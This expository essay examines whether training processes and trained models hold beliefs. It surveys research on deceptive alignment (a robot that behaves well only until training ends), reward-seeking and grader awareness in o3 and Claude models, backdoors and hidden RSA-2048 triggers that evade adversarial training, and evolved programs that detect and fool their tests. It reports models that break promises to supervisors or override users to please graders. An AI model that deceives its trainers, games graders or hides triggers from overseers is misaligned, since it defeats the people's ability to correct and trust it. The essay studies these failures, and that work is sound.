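Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem about what a system must already contain to cope with such changes without retraining. They consider an agent that is told how conditions have changed before it makes a decision. If the agent does well under a large enough range of changes, an observer can reconstruct an approximate model of what causes what in its environment from its decisions alone. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's results and the best possible ones. For small regrets, the error in the reconstructed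 model grows in proportion to the regret, and with zero regret the model is exact.

A simplified case shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose an agent bets on whether a hospital patient has a fever. We tell it that a certain fraction of patients, chosen at random, have taken a drug that always removes fever. It bets on fever when the fraction is small and against fever once the fraction passes 37.5%. At that point it must be treating the bet as even, so its decisions fit a fever rate of 80% among patients without the drug, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. We can then repeat the questions after telling it that someone has infected every patient with flu, and again after saying that someone has cured them all. If the agent switches at different points in the two cases, we can infer from its bets alone how much it takes flu to cause fever.

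Richens and Everitt tested a procedure of this kind on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. The reconstructed models contained more errors when the agents had higher regret, as the theorem implies.

The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, which is demanding, and the reconstruction fails in rare, finely balanced environments. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as bets and diagnoses. This excludes steering a car, although Richens and Everitt expect an extension to be possible. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which deals with agents that do act on their environment, shows that the scope of an agent's goals matters, because an agent that cares only about the immediate result of each action can behave optimally without learning the probabilities of the different results.

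The word "learned" is also somewhat imprecise. The proof shows that the agent's decisions, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent stores such a model in a recognisable form or uses it.

Richens and Everitt distinguish this ability from retraining. They say that an agent can adapt by generalising from what it has already learned or by training again in the new conditions, and their result about agents concerns the first kind of adaptation. For systems that do train on data from new conditions, they conclude instead that if some training method produces a good policy for every change, given the data available for each, then a causal model must be recoverable from all the data together.

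In the spam filter example, spam causes badly formatted dates, and not the other way round. A training system can't learn this from the old mail alone, which shows only how often the two occur together and so fits causation in either direction. But suppose the company learns that spammers have doubled their output, and then sees bad dates become more common in unlabelled mail. That is evidence that spam causes the bad dates. A training system with both sets of mail could use this to produce a filter suited to the new conditions. The new filter would still be two numbers, neither of which represents the direction of causation.

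The steering network is similar. A weight of 1 suits the normal car and a weight of −1 suits the rewired one, but neither number represents how the wiring affects the right command. That relation appears only when we compare the networks the training system would produce for the two cars. Before retraining, the system doesn't contain the relation in any form it could use, because it has to drive the car to find out which way the car goes. So when the adaptation comes from retraining, it seems wrong to credit either the network or the training system with a causal model in advance. The training system can reliably get the part of the model it currently needs, but it does so by learning the missing fact from driving the car.

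Engineers could instead train a single network with a memory of the last few seconds in both kinds of car, so that it makes a small test correction at the start of each drive and detects which way the car moves. Its parameters would still be frozen, but it would adjust to the mechanic's mistake within a few metres. This network would itself be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

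## A learned optimizer and the optimizer that produced it

The steering network with a memory learns a little on each drive, although its parameters stay frozen. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider a further possibility, that a trained model searches for good actions. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches for parameters that score well, and so does a program that plans delivery routes. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

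If training produces a network that plans, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. The base objective is the score used in training, and the mesa-objective is the score the network uses to compare its plans. AlphaZero doesn't quite qualify as a mesa-optimizer because DeepMind's engineers wrote its search, but a network that learned to run such a search in its own layers would.

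Whether training favours such a network may depend on how varied the task is. Hubinger and colleagues measure searching in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose gradient descent can do P bits of searching in total, and the task has N kinds of situation that each need a different response. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of the total. The remaining bits go into tuning the network's responses, and all N situations have to share them, but the network can spend its own x bits afresh each time. So each situation gets

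$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose training has P = 10,000 bits of optimization power to divide among N situations, and producing a network that does x bits of its own searching in each situation uses f(x) = x² of those bits. The best value of x is then N/2. With ten situations, the best network does 5 bits of searching and gets 1,002.5 bits per situation, compared with 1,000 if it did no searching, a gain of 0.25%. With a hundred situations, it does 50 bits and gets 125 instead of 100, a gain of 25%. Hubinger and colleagues say this is only a toy model, but it suggests why a varied world might favour planning over fixed habits.

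"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) predicted that learned optimizers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Today's language models often write out several plans and choose one, which looks a lot like search, but it is hard to say whether anything inside them works as an explicit objective.

### Why the two objectives can differ

Gradient descent doesn't set the network's objective directly. It changes the parameters according to how well the resulting behaviour scores, which Hubinger and colleagues write as

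$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy that a network with parameters θ produces by optimizing its own objective. That objective affects the training score only through the policy, so two objectives that lead to the same behaviour get the same score. In CoinRun, this happened with reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

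A training system may make little use of its own information, as an example from Hubinger and colleagues shows. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network whose objective is button presses and a network whose objective is light will both press as often as they can. An engineer could tell from the training record that the reward was for the light, because it arrives with the light and not with the press. But both networks already get the maximum reward, so this information doesn't lead training to select one over the other, and the training system has it only in the way that Flint's data recorder has its footage.

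Training can even favour a false belief. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly thinks that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. This robot cleans well and gets a high score. If it learned that the dirt still exists, it would stop cleaning. A high score is therefore evidence that the robot's beliefs and aims together lead to clean floors, but the beliefs may be wrong. This is a problem for the view that training justifies a model's beliefs in the way process reliabilists describe, since they require a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

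### Two ways in for the training objective

With enough varied training, a learned optimizer might come to represent the base objective in full. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this representation could be in either its own objective or its model of the world.

They illustrate the problem with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Corner A is at the top left and corner B at the top right. Training rewards the robot for reaching A, but the robot starts out preferring B. To see how training could change its preference, suppose it gives A a score a of 0 and B a score b of 1, and chooses a route to A with probability

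$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

At first p is 0.27. If the robot happens to go to A and gets a reward of 1, a standard reinforcement-learning update raises a by η(1 − p) and lowers b by the same amount. With η = 1, the scores become 0.73 and 0.27, and p rises to 0.61. After two more rewarded visits, p is 0.84. The robot now prefers A, and it can do so without knowing that it was in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this internalization.

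In the other case, the robot learns what the training rewards but still wants B. Suppose it knows that it will run five times, that only the first two runs are training, and that going to B in either of those would lead to an update that made it prefer A from then on. It wants to reach B in as many runs as possible. If it goes to B in the first run, it will get there only once, but if it goes to A in both training runs, it can reach B in the remaining three, so it goes to A. Its preferences hardly change, because the update contains the factor 1 − p, which is close to zero for a robot that is almost certain to choose A. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

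This second robot has a better claim to know the training objective than the training system does. Its belief about the objective is true and, we can suppose, based on good evidence, and it acts on it. The training system contains the reward rule, but only as code that it runs. It has nothing that represents the rule as the purpose of the training, and it gives the same reward whether a robot goes to A because it likes A or because it is waiting for training to end.

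How information reaches a model doesn't always determine whether it changes the model's goals or its beliefs. Hubinger and colleagues mostly associate parameter updates with changes in goals, and inputs with changes in beliefs. For example, a model that forecasts technology shares might read about AI training in its data and infer its own situation. But they add in a footnote that updates can also supply information that never becomes a goal. An update might strengthen the robot's expectation that going to A will be rewarded without changing its preference for B. They also describe a mixed case, in which the model's objective comes to refer to its beliefs about the training, so that its goal is whatever the training rewards.

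Hubinger's follow-up, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, raises the concern that a model could learn the true reward from its input before gradient descent has changed its goal.

### Trying candidates and planning ahead

Gradient descent and the robot both search, but they may need different things to do so. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process can try any candidate and get feedback on it, and only the final choice matters. A controller gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path, and every turn affects where it can go next. Demski counts both gradient descent and natural selection as selection.

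Both selection processes and controllers can work without beliefs. Gradient descent can run for millions of steps on feedback alone, without anything that predicts which network will work. A thermostat is a controller, and it works with just a sensor and a switch. Demski adds the example of plants, which achieve complicated things without any apparent target inside them.

Some selection algorithms also build a model of which candidates are likely to score well, and use it to decide what to try next. Demski compares this to control, since every trial uses computing time that the search can't get back. Gradient descent reduces the number of trials in a modest way, by calculating a slope and taking a single step instead of testing every small change to the parameters and keeping the best one.

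How the candidates get their scores seems to matter more. Gradient descent scores parameters by running them on the training data. A planning robot has to score routes it hasn't taken, so something inside it must stand in for what would happen. That stand-in can be wrong about the world, which makes it much more plausible as a belief than a slope is. Demski similarly connects the distinction between selection and control with the difference between a map and the territory, because a controller that plans searches inside a map.

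By this test, some training systems contain something like a belief. Engineers can train a network to control a robot in a physics simulation. If the simulated floor is less slippery than the real one, training will produce a network suited to the wrong floor, and the error will have been in the training system before it was in the network. Whoever wrote the simulator may have kept a default value for friction without ever thinking about the floor. We would usually blame that person for the error, but in that case nobody held the mistaken belief.

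### Humans and evolution

Hubinger and colleagues offer human beings as an example of a learned optimizer. Evolution, roughly, selects organisms for passing on their genes. Plants pass on their genes without planning, but humans plan, and they aim for things like food and company rather than copies of their genes. Those aims are much easier to act on. A child that cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child that dislikes pain can skip the calculation. But human aims can also diverge from passing on genes, as when people decide not to have children.

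Humans also show how something can learn from its inputs what it was selected for. People discovered natural selection by studying the world, and they know something about it that nothing in the process itself represents. A biologist who understands it thoroughly still doesn't usually want as many descendants as possible.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) criticises the inference that a model will want reward because training selects it for getting reward. Turner thinks the same reasoning would wrongly predict that organisms want genetic fitness, because evolution selected for it. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because it strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment are probably about rubbish, so the reward strengthens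 those. Later the robot may learn what the button does. It could then press the button itself, but this would make it more interested in buttons and less in rubbish, so it has a reason not to.

This doesn't conflict with the distinction between the two optimizers, because Turner relies on it. Like the robot that wants B, the rubbish robot has an accurate picture of what reinforces it and wants something else, though the rubbish robot has nothing to hide. Turner goes further than Hubinger and colleagues by denying that reward expresses a goal at all. If that is right, the purpose of the training is a fact about the engineers, not about the update rule.

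Turner limits the argument to methods in which reward adjusts a policy directly, without planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero is a fairly good example, because it searches for moves with a high estimated result. Turner also hadn't analysed reinforcement learning on language models already trained on human text. Such a model has already learned about rewards and graders from that text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen its existing computations about them. Turner has since become less sceptical for this reason.

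Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against the analogy between evolution and AI training. In evolution, each generation learns throughout life and then dies, and selection takes only one small step per generation. At two brain updates a second for twenty years, a person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection. AI developers don't train models this way. Pope also argues that modern humans grew up in a new environment and learned from it, so they are the result of a different training run, not ancestral humans moved to a new environment. If so, their use of contraception doesn't show how a trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

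*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that Pope's post is misleading about evolutionary history, and disputes the claim that everything a generation of animals learned is lost when it dies. Many young songbirds, for example, learn their songs from older birds. But this doesn't affect the point about separate training runs, which seems right and makes human behaviour poor evidence about how often AI goals will go wrong. The analogy still has a more modest use, since a single biologist is enough to show that something can understand the process that selected it without wanting what it was selected for. Hubinger and colleagues presented evolution as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, and said that the analogy wouldn't survive close scrutiny.

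*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* makes the opposite complaint, that humans haven't failed by evolution's standard, because human intelligence has enormously increased the number of copies of human genes. This is a fair point about the outcome so far, but success so far doesn't show that the goals match, since the robot that wants B also has a perfect record during its first two runs.

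### What language models represent about their graders

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores a language model's answers, and researchers can look for signs that the model represents the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) do this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog. They define metagaming as reasoning about scoring or monitoring that lies outside the story in the prompt. They studied OpenAI's o3 during a stretch of training that aimed to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it wasn't training on tests of that kind. Metagaming in general also increased on ordinary engineering tasks. In one test it rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same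 length, so the increase wasn't just a result of writing more.

Not all of this reasoning amounts to knowledge. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction. Written reasoning may also be incomplete. In one test, metagaming fell from 55% of samples at the end of this stretch to 3% in the released model. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had developed better motives or had stopped writing down the old ones.

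In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking without relying on what models write. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. With a late checkpoint of o3, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. With an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

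A later checkpoint might be better at absorbing documents, or more responsive to authority in general. Højmark and colleagues tested this with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, models increasingly sided with the grader over another authority, but the results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and EU law. The researchers also checked several other explanations and found none adequate.

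Højmark and colleagues also describe evidence that Anthropic found inside two of its Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes with Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes showed that the model represented easily cheated environments differently from others, and this difference grew during training. When the researchers steered the model's activity against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This steering result is stronger evidence than the chess probes gave, because it suggests that Fable 5 was using what it represented.

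These results count to some extent against Turner's expectation that trained models won't care much about reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues use a broader standard, based only on how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Breaking a promise to finish a task doesn't meet Turner's definition, since the task gets done. One of their transcripts comes closer: a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose that transcript as a striking example, so it doesn't show that the model does this reliably.

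The experiment with invented documents also separates two things that reinforcement learning might have taught o3. The belief that the grader preferred finished tasks or honesty came from the documents, not the earlier training, but the model's tendency to act on such beliefs had grown during training. This looks like the mixed case in which a model wants whatever the training rewards and uses its beliefs about the world to work out what that is. But a model that wanted something else, and pleased graders only to avoid being modified, would respond to the documents in the same way. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish these two possibilities.

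## The deceptive model copied into a lookup table

A grader can't reward good motives if it can't tell them from bad ones, and the same problem arises with anything else the model knows and the grader doesn't. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight. For example, a program being trained to write original fiction might instead copy a story from an obscure book, and an overseer who can't search every book will reward it for the copy.

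Suppose a polished story is worth 9 points and a rough one 6, but a stolen story is worth nothing. An overseer who thinks that any story has a 10% chance of being stolen will give the polished story 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points and the rough one 5.4. If the program wrote the rough story itself and stole the polished one, these rewards will teach it to steal. An overseer who knew what the program knew would give the rough story 6 points and the polished one 0.

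An overseer can be cleverer than the model and still be unable to judge its output. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a program that fills in part of a Sudoku with many possible solutions. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but it will probably reach a different solution, so it can't tell whether the program's part fits into a complete one. The program could settle this by showing the rest of its solution. The problem is harder if the overseer wants pictures of cats with no secret messages hidden in them because, as a comment on the entry notes, there is no short proof that a picture is good, though there may be one that it is bad.

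Christiano traces the model's advantage to training. Gradient descent selects parameters that lead to good actions, and being able to reason about the world helps a model act well. The overseer can study the same data but may not learn everything the model did. If it did, and we could trust its beliefs over the model's and our own, the problem would go away, at least while training lasts. A model that always took the better-rewarded action would then be taking the action the overseer thought was better, and we would have no grounds to disagree.

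### Every reasonable way to ascribe beliefs

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to define an overseer that we could trust in this way. To find out what the overseer believes, we simply ask it and accept the answer. This would fail with a liar, or with someone who speaks only Spanish, but the overseer's answers are what we plan to rely on. It is harder to say what the other computation, which Christiano calls C, believes. C can be a trained model or anything else a computer runs.

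One method is to ask C questions in a suitable code, then either believe its answers or work out which beliefs would explain them. Another is to assume that C is trying to achieve something. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may suggest that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi, or turns gained. We can also ask what C's behaviour depends on. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327, but would have output 0 if that number were not prime, we might say it knows that 113,327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this test precise, since 113,327 could hardly have failed to be prime. We can also apply any of these methods to one part of C, or to C under certain conditions, so a system that answers differently in English and Spanish could have two sets of beliefs.

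Christiano doesn't choose between the methods, and doesn't claim there is a single answer even to what a person really believes. The overseer has to do better than every set of beliefs a reasonable method would ascribe to C. These sets include strange ones, such as the beliefs a chess program would have if it were only trying to look human.

A method is reasonable, roughly, if it doesn't do the "hard work" itself. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, illustrates this with a program that answers yes to every question, including whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. You shouldn't credit that program with believing a theorem that took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. The same rule seems to exclude the imaginary ultimatum that would explain the spam filter's behaviour. Christiano admits that this is the least formal part of the definition and relies on examples to show which methods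 are reasonable.

### Whose estimate to trust

The overseer can't be more accurate than C about everything. Even someone who learns a true fact will change some of their other beliefs for the worse. Christiano also gave up on comparing what the two know, having "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief". The definition depends instead on whom we would trust:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\right]$$

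Here X is any quantity that can't be infinitely large or small. 𝔼 gives our own best estimates, 𝔼¹ gives the overseer's, and 𝔼² gives those that we have ascribed to C. Φ is a piece of information about the overseer's beliefs and C's beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is therefore our estimate of X once we have learned Φ, and the right side is what we would then expect the overseer's estimate to be. If the two sides agree for every X and every Φ, the overseer's beliefs dominate C's from our point of view. Nothing we could find out about C's beliefs would make us depart from the overseer's. (Φ has to be "nice", which roughly means that it is simple to state and concerns a limited number of beliefs, each known only approximately. Without some such limit, an X that was itself about the beliefs could lead to a paradox.)

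Suppose the fiction program writes 1,000 stories, steals 100 of them, and knows which ones it stole. Let X be 1 if a story is stolen and 0 if it isn't. The overseer estimates X at 0.1 for every story, which is right on average. Now let Φ be the fact that the program is certain it stole a particular story. Given Φ, our estimate of X for that story is 1, but the overseer's is still 0.1, so the equation fails.

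Suppose the overseer now has a library, which lets it catch 60 of the 100 stolen stories. It estimates X at 1 for those 60 and at 40/940, or about 0.04, for each of the others. The overseer's average estimate over the 100 stories that the program knows it stole is 0.62, while ours is still 1. The overseer dominates the program on this question only if it catches all 100.

However, it doesn't have to match lucky guesses. Two tiny programs could have opposite beliefs about P versus NP, the open problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One of them must be right, as Shah points out, but its belief shouldn't change anyone's mind. Christiano notes that we might trust one of two computations and not the other even when their outputs are identical, because one worked the answer out and the other had it written in.

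No fixed overseer could dominate every possible computation C, so Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the complexity of C and writes the overseer as A[C]. The overseer is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

The definition awkwardly depends on who is asking. If you have just thought of a random number, an overseer that doesn't know it can't satisfy the equation for you. Christiano accepts this but expects a better definition to avoid it, probably by dealing with justified belief directly.

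### Replacing the deceiver with a table

In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger asks what happens when the deception has already happened elsewhere. The post starts with a model that deceives its programmers. To borrow an example from Christiano, suppose the model designs computers, and its design for a power station contains a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. The model tells the programmers that the design is secure. Something inside the model represents the backdoor, so at least one reasonable method would ascribe to the model a belief that it doesn't state. An overseer that examined the model closely enough could discover the deception.

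Now someone runs the model on every request it could receive, writes each answer in a table, and deletes the model. When the request for the power station's computer comes in, a short program finds the right row and prints the model's design, including the backdoor. The table contains no hidden reasoning, so an overseer that judged honesty only by a system's internal reasoning would pass it, even though the power station would be no safer than before.

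Nobody could build such a table for a real language model. Even one row for each ten-word request, from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, would mean about 10<sup>47</sup> rows. But Hubinger worries that training could produce a model that, like the table, gives harmful answers without containing the reasoning that led to them. This could happen through distillation, in which engineers train a new model to reproduce the behaviour of a more powerful system. Even if researchers made everything inside the new model transparent, they could not guarantee that it was safe unless they could also make the process that trained it transparent.

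Christiano replied in a comment that the table is easy to dominate, and that an overseer of the table alone can ignore any malicious thinking that went into designing it. But the training process that produced the table can be hard to dominate, and Christiano thinks that process is the proper target. Shah also concluded that the overseer has to be universal with respect to the whole training process, not just the final model.

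The rule about hard work offers an explanation of why the table can be called easy even though it prints a backdoor that nobody has noticed. Someone might say that the table believes the backdoor will let attackers in. But to find that belief they would have to analyse the design until they discovered the backdoor, so the hard work would be in ascribing the belief. With the original model, they would only have had to extract what the model had already worked out.

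This explanation depends heavily on a vague rule. One of Christiano's methods infers a chess program's beliefs from its moves alone, and a table of the same moves would support the same inference. If we can reasonably treat the backdoor design the same way, then the table is harder to dominate, and an overseer could be required to know about the backdoor without considering the table's history. Hubinger's example fully works only against overseers that look for beliefs in a system's inner workings, as the post makes clear.

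Hubinger and Christiano also used slightly different definitions. In Hubinger's version, a system is universal if its own stated beliefs give us as much information as any other beliefs we could ascribe to it. This makes universality a kind of honesty in the model, whereas Christiano's original version makes it a kind of superiority in the overseer. Christiano thought Hubinger's was probably the better approach in the long run.

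### A search together with its result

Christiano's original post already included the process that produces a model. In one of its main examples, C is the whole procedure of taking a set of labelled images, searching through simple programs for one that labels them well, and running that program on a new image. If the program responds to a curve typical of dogs, we can ascribe to C the belief that the new image contains the curve. We expect that belief to be accurate because the program did well on the old images.

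Anyone who searches through enough computations may find a harmful one that tricks the overseer, so Christiano applies the condition to "the entire process including the selection". When C is the training of a neural network, the overseer could be a debate between AI systems with access to the network's weights and activations throughout training.

A calculation shows why the selection has to be included. Suppose a search looks for a program that can tell when Bob is bluffing at poker, and it tests each candidate on 20 old hands. A program that guesses at random will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If the search tried a thousand programs and one had a perfect record, luck is an unlikely explanation. If it tried ten million, about ten should have perfect records by luck alone. The winning program could be identical in both cases. How far we should trust it depends on how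 many others the search tried, which we can't learn from the program.

An overseer with access to the training data can sometimes work out why a program succeeds. The poker program might use the rule that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. The overseer can check that this rule fits the hands in the training data, conclude by Bayes' theorem that it is probably true, and then follow the program's deductions in each new hand.

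Christiano worries more about programs that work in ways nobody understands. In one invented example, a program fills in a large grid of numbers to forecast whether the stock market will rise. Among all the grids that satisfy certain constraints, it picks the one that maximizes a particular formula. One number is the forecast. The others could be estimates of facts about the world, but the program doesn't label them. To dominate this program, the overseer would have to find an interpretation of the numbers that explains both the constraints and the successful forecasts.

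There may be an argument for why this program works, but Christiano points out that finding the argument is a separate problem from finding the program and could be much harder. A search that keeps whichever program forecasts best doesn't have to find the argument. So even if the whole search is the right thing to oversee, we can't assume that it knows why its result works.

### Beliefs or only a history

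When a reader asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, Christiano replied that the definition doesn't assume "any fact of the matter" about what a system believes. You can say that the algorithm believes the rules of addition, or that it has opinions about which sums please God, but neither description makes it harder to dominate. A computation is hard to dominate because it does real work, and that work makes the beliefs we ascribe to it accurate.

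This weakens the case that a training process believes things. Calling the process hard to dominate means that it does work whose results an overseer might miss. Christiano deliberately leaves out whether it also has beliefs in a stricter sense. Overseers have good reason to consider too many possible beliefs rather than too few, since missing a fact is worse for them than considering a belief that nobody holds. Their list of possible beliefs is therefore poor evidence about who actually has any.

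In Hubinger's example, the deceptive model that someone copied into the lookup table plausibly had beliefs. Suppose a swindler dictates a fraudulent letter in Hungarian to a typist who doesn't know the language. The typist's desk will contain no notes about the fraud, so the police should find out who else was in the office. If they catch the swindler, though, they won't conclude that the office also knew about the fraud. Likewise, if a deceptive model was running during distillation, the training system knew about the backdoor only in the sense that one of its parts did. If the harmful rows had got into the table simply because they scored well, there would have been no deceptive model to find.

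Christiano also thinks a process can produce something useful without knowing anything its overseer doesn't. The example is linear regression, which fits a straight line (or its equivalent with more variables) to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing a good linear model by hand, but Christiano thinks linear regression "probably doesn't know anything you don't".

The spam filter is closely related to linear regression. An overseer with the same mail could count the messages with bad dates and calculate the filter's weight with one logarithm. After that, learning the weight shouldn't change any estimate about spam. Training saved the engineers some effort, but it didn't produce a filter with more information than the overseer had.

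The overseer's task becomes harder when a method it trusts also implies things it can't check. Christiano's example is the mathematician Ramanujan, who was famous for reaching theorems by intuition. You might come to trust his intuition by comparing it with proofs, then find that it also suggests other facts you can't verify. The simplest explanation of his record may be that his intuition is reliable in general, in which case you can use it for those facts too. Someone objected that "reliable only where I can check" might be almost as likely. Christiano asked where that probability came from, and added that such a pattern leads to catastrophe only if something is actively working towards one. The robot that visits corner A only until training ends would be such a case.

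Hubinger's argument therefore supports the conclusion that a model's history can be evidence for or against trusting it, even when the model itself looks the same either way. Reliabilists give a similar role to the process that produces a belief.

### A policy that waits for RSA-2048

Even an overseer that knows everything a model knows may be unable to make it misbehave in a test. Christiano's deliberately silly example is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. The model can recognize the primes without knowing them in advance, by storing RSA-2048 and checking whether two numbers in its input multiply to give it. If the model used 3,233 instead, a tester could find the factors, 53 and 61, in a minute and trigger the bad behavior.

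The trigger is a long way off, but not permanently out of reach. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896, a smaller number from the same family, in September 2026 using Claude and idle graphics processors. By 1 December nobody had factored RSA-2048, which the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* estimates to be about 35 billion times harder by the best known classical method.

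Adversarial training aims to prevent bad behaviour by having a second system look for inputs that make the model misbehave, then training the model to behave well on them. Here the second system could understand the model perfectly and still fail, because it would have to factor RSA-2048 to write the input that triggers the misbehaviour. Shah adds that universality doesn't solve this problem by itself. It ensures that the overseer knows what the model knows now, but the model can't really be said to know that it will turn on us later.

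The primes show how the rule about hard work separates information from belief. RSA-2048 has only one pair of prime factors, so by the standard measure of information, a model that stores the number already contains them. But anyone who wanted to credit the model with knowing the primes would have to factor the number first, so all the hard work would be in the ascription.

The record of rewards won't help either. As long as the primes never appear in training, a model with the RSA-2048 trigger gets exactly the same rewards as a model without it. An overseer could study every score from the training run and learn nothing about the trigger, so it would have to look inside the model. The lookup table poses the opposite problem, since an overseer could examine it and miss what its history would have revealed.

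Christiano's proposal is to let the second system describe a situation without producing it. This system could specify a world in which the model had seen the factors of RSA-2048, and the engineers could penalise the model if it would behave badly there. This requires some way to read or alter the model's internal states, and readers who discussed the idea saw two difficulties. A model could disguise its trigger, and telling whether two circuits compute the same thing generally takes a lot of computation. The trigger could also be an input whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Such an input very probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so the overseer couldn't be certain that any input would set off the trigger.

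## Training that exploits its evaluator when no one intends it

A system can get past a test without containing anything about tests, unlike a model with a hidden trigger, which contains something an overseer could find. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from the work of Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who was studying how populations evolve to cope with high mutation rates. His organisms were computer programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors. An organism that performed certain tasks ran faster and so made more copies.

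Ofria wanted to keep this advantage out of the experiment. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment gave every mutant the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs and to replicate quickly everywhere else.

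Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the ordinary ones. This helped, but replication rates still rose because some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. If each mutant in a group performs a task in half its runs, half of the group will look ordinary during the test and survive. Their exact copies aren't tested, because only new mutants are. If these mutants also leave an average of 1.5 copies for every copy an ordinary organism leaves, the group shrinks to 0.5 of its original size relative to the ordinary organisms, then grows to 0.75 after one round of copying and 1.125 after two. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

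### What recognised the test

The first kind of organism had a rule that amounted to "stop copying when these inputs arrive". It had no concept of a test, just as the cuckoo chick has no concept of competing for food. The code that deleted fast mutants only compared two numbers. Ofria knew there was a test, but didn't know at first that its inputs made it detectable.

Two selection pressures are enough to explain this result. Fast copiers were eliminated in the test but left more descendants outside it, so organisms that were slow in the test and fast outside it did best. The constant inputs let organisms behave differently in the two places. Someone who understood the whole arrangement could have predicted this outcome, but the population reached it only because suitable mutations occurred.

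Sometimes selection doesn't favour the program that exposes a flaw in the scoring. In another of Lehman and colleagues' stories, researchers were evolving repairs to faulty software, and they scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files when it ran. With the files gone, the researchers' scoring code gave every program perfect marks. The deletion gave the program no advantage over the others, so it looks like an accident.

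### Harmless thoughts that score well

Something similar could happen to a language model. Informed oversight, where the overseer knows whatever the model knows, should catch a model that plans to fool its grader. But a model might be thinking about something unrelated to the grader and still happen to reach an answer that the grader overrates. The model would keep thinking that way only because training had rewarded it.

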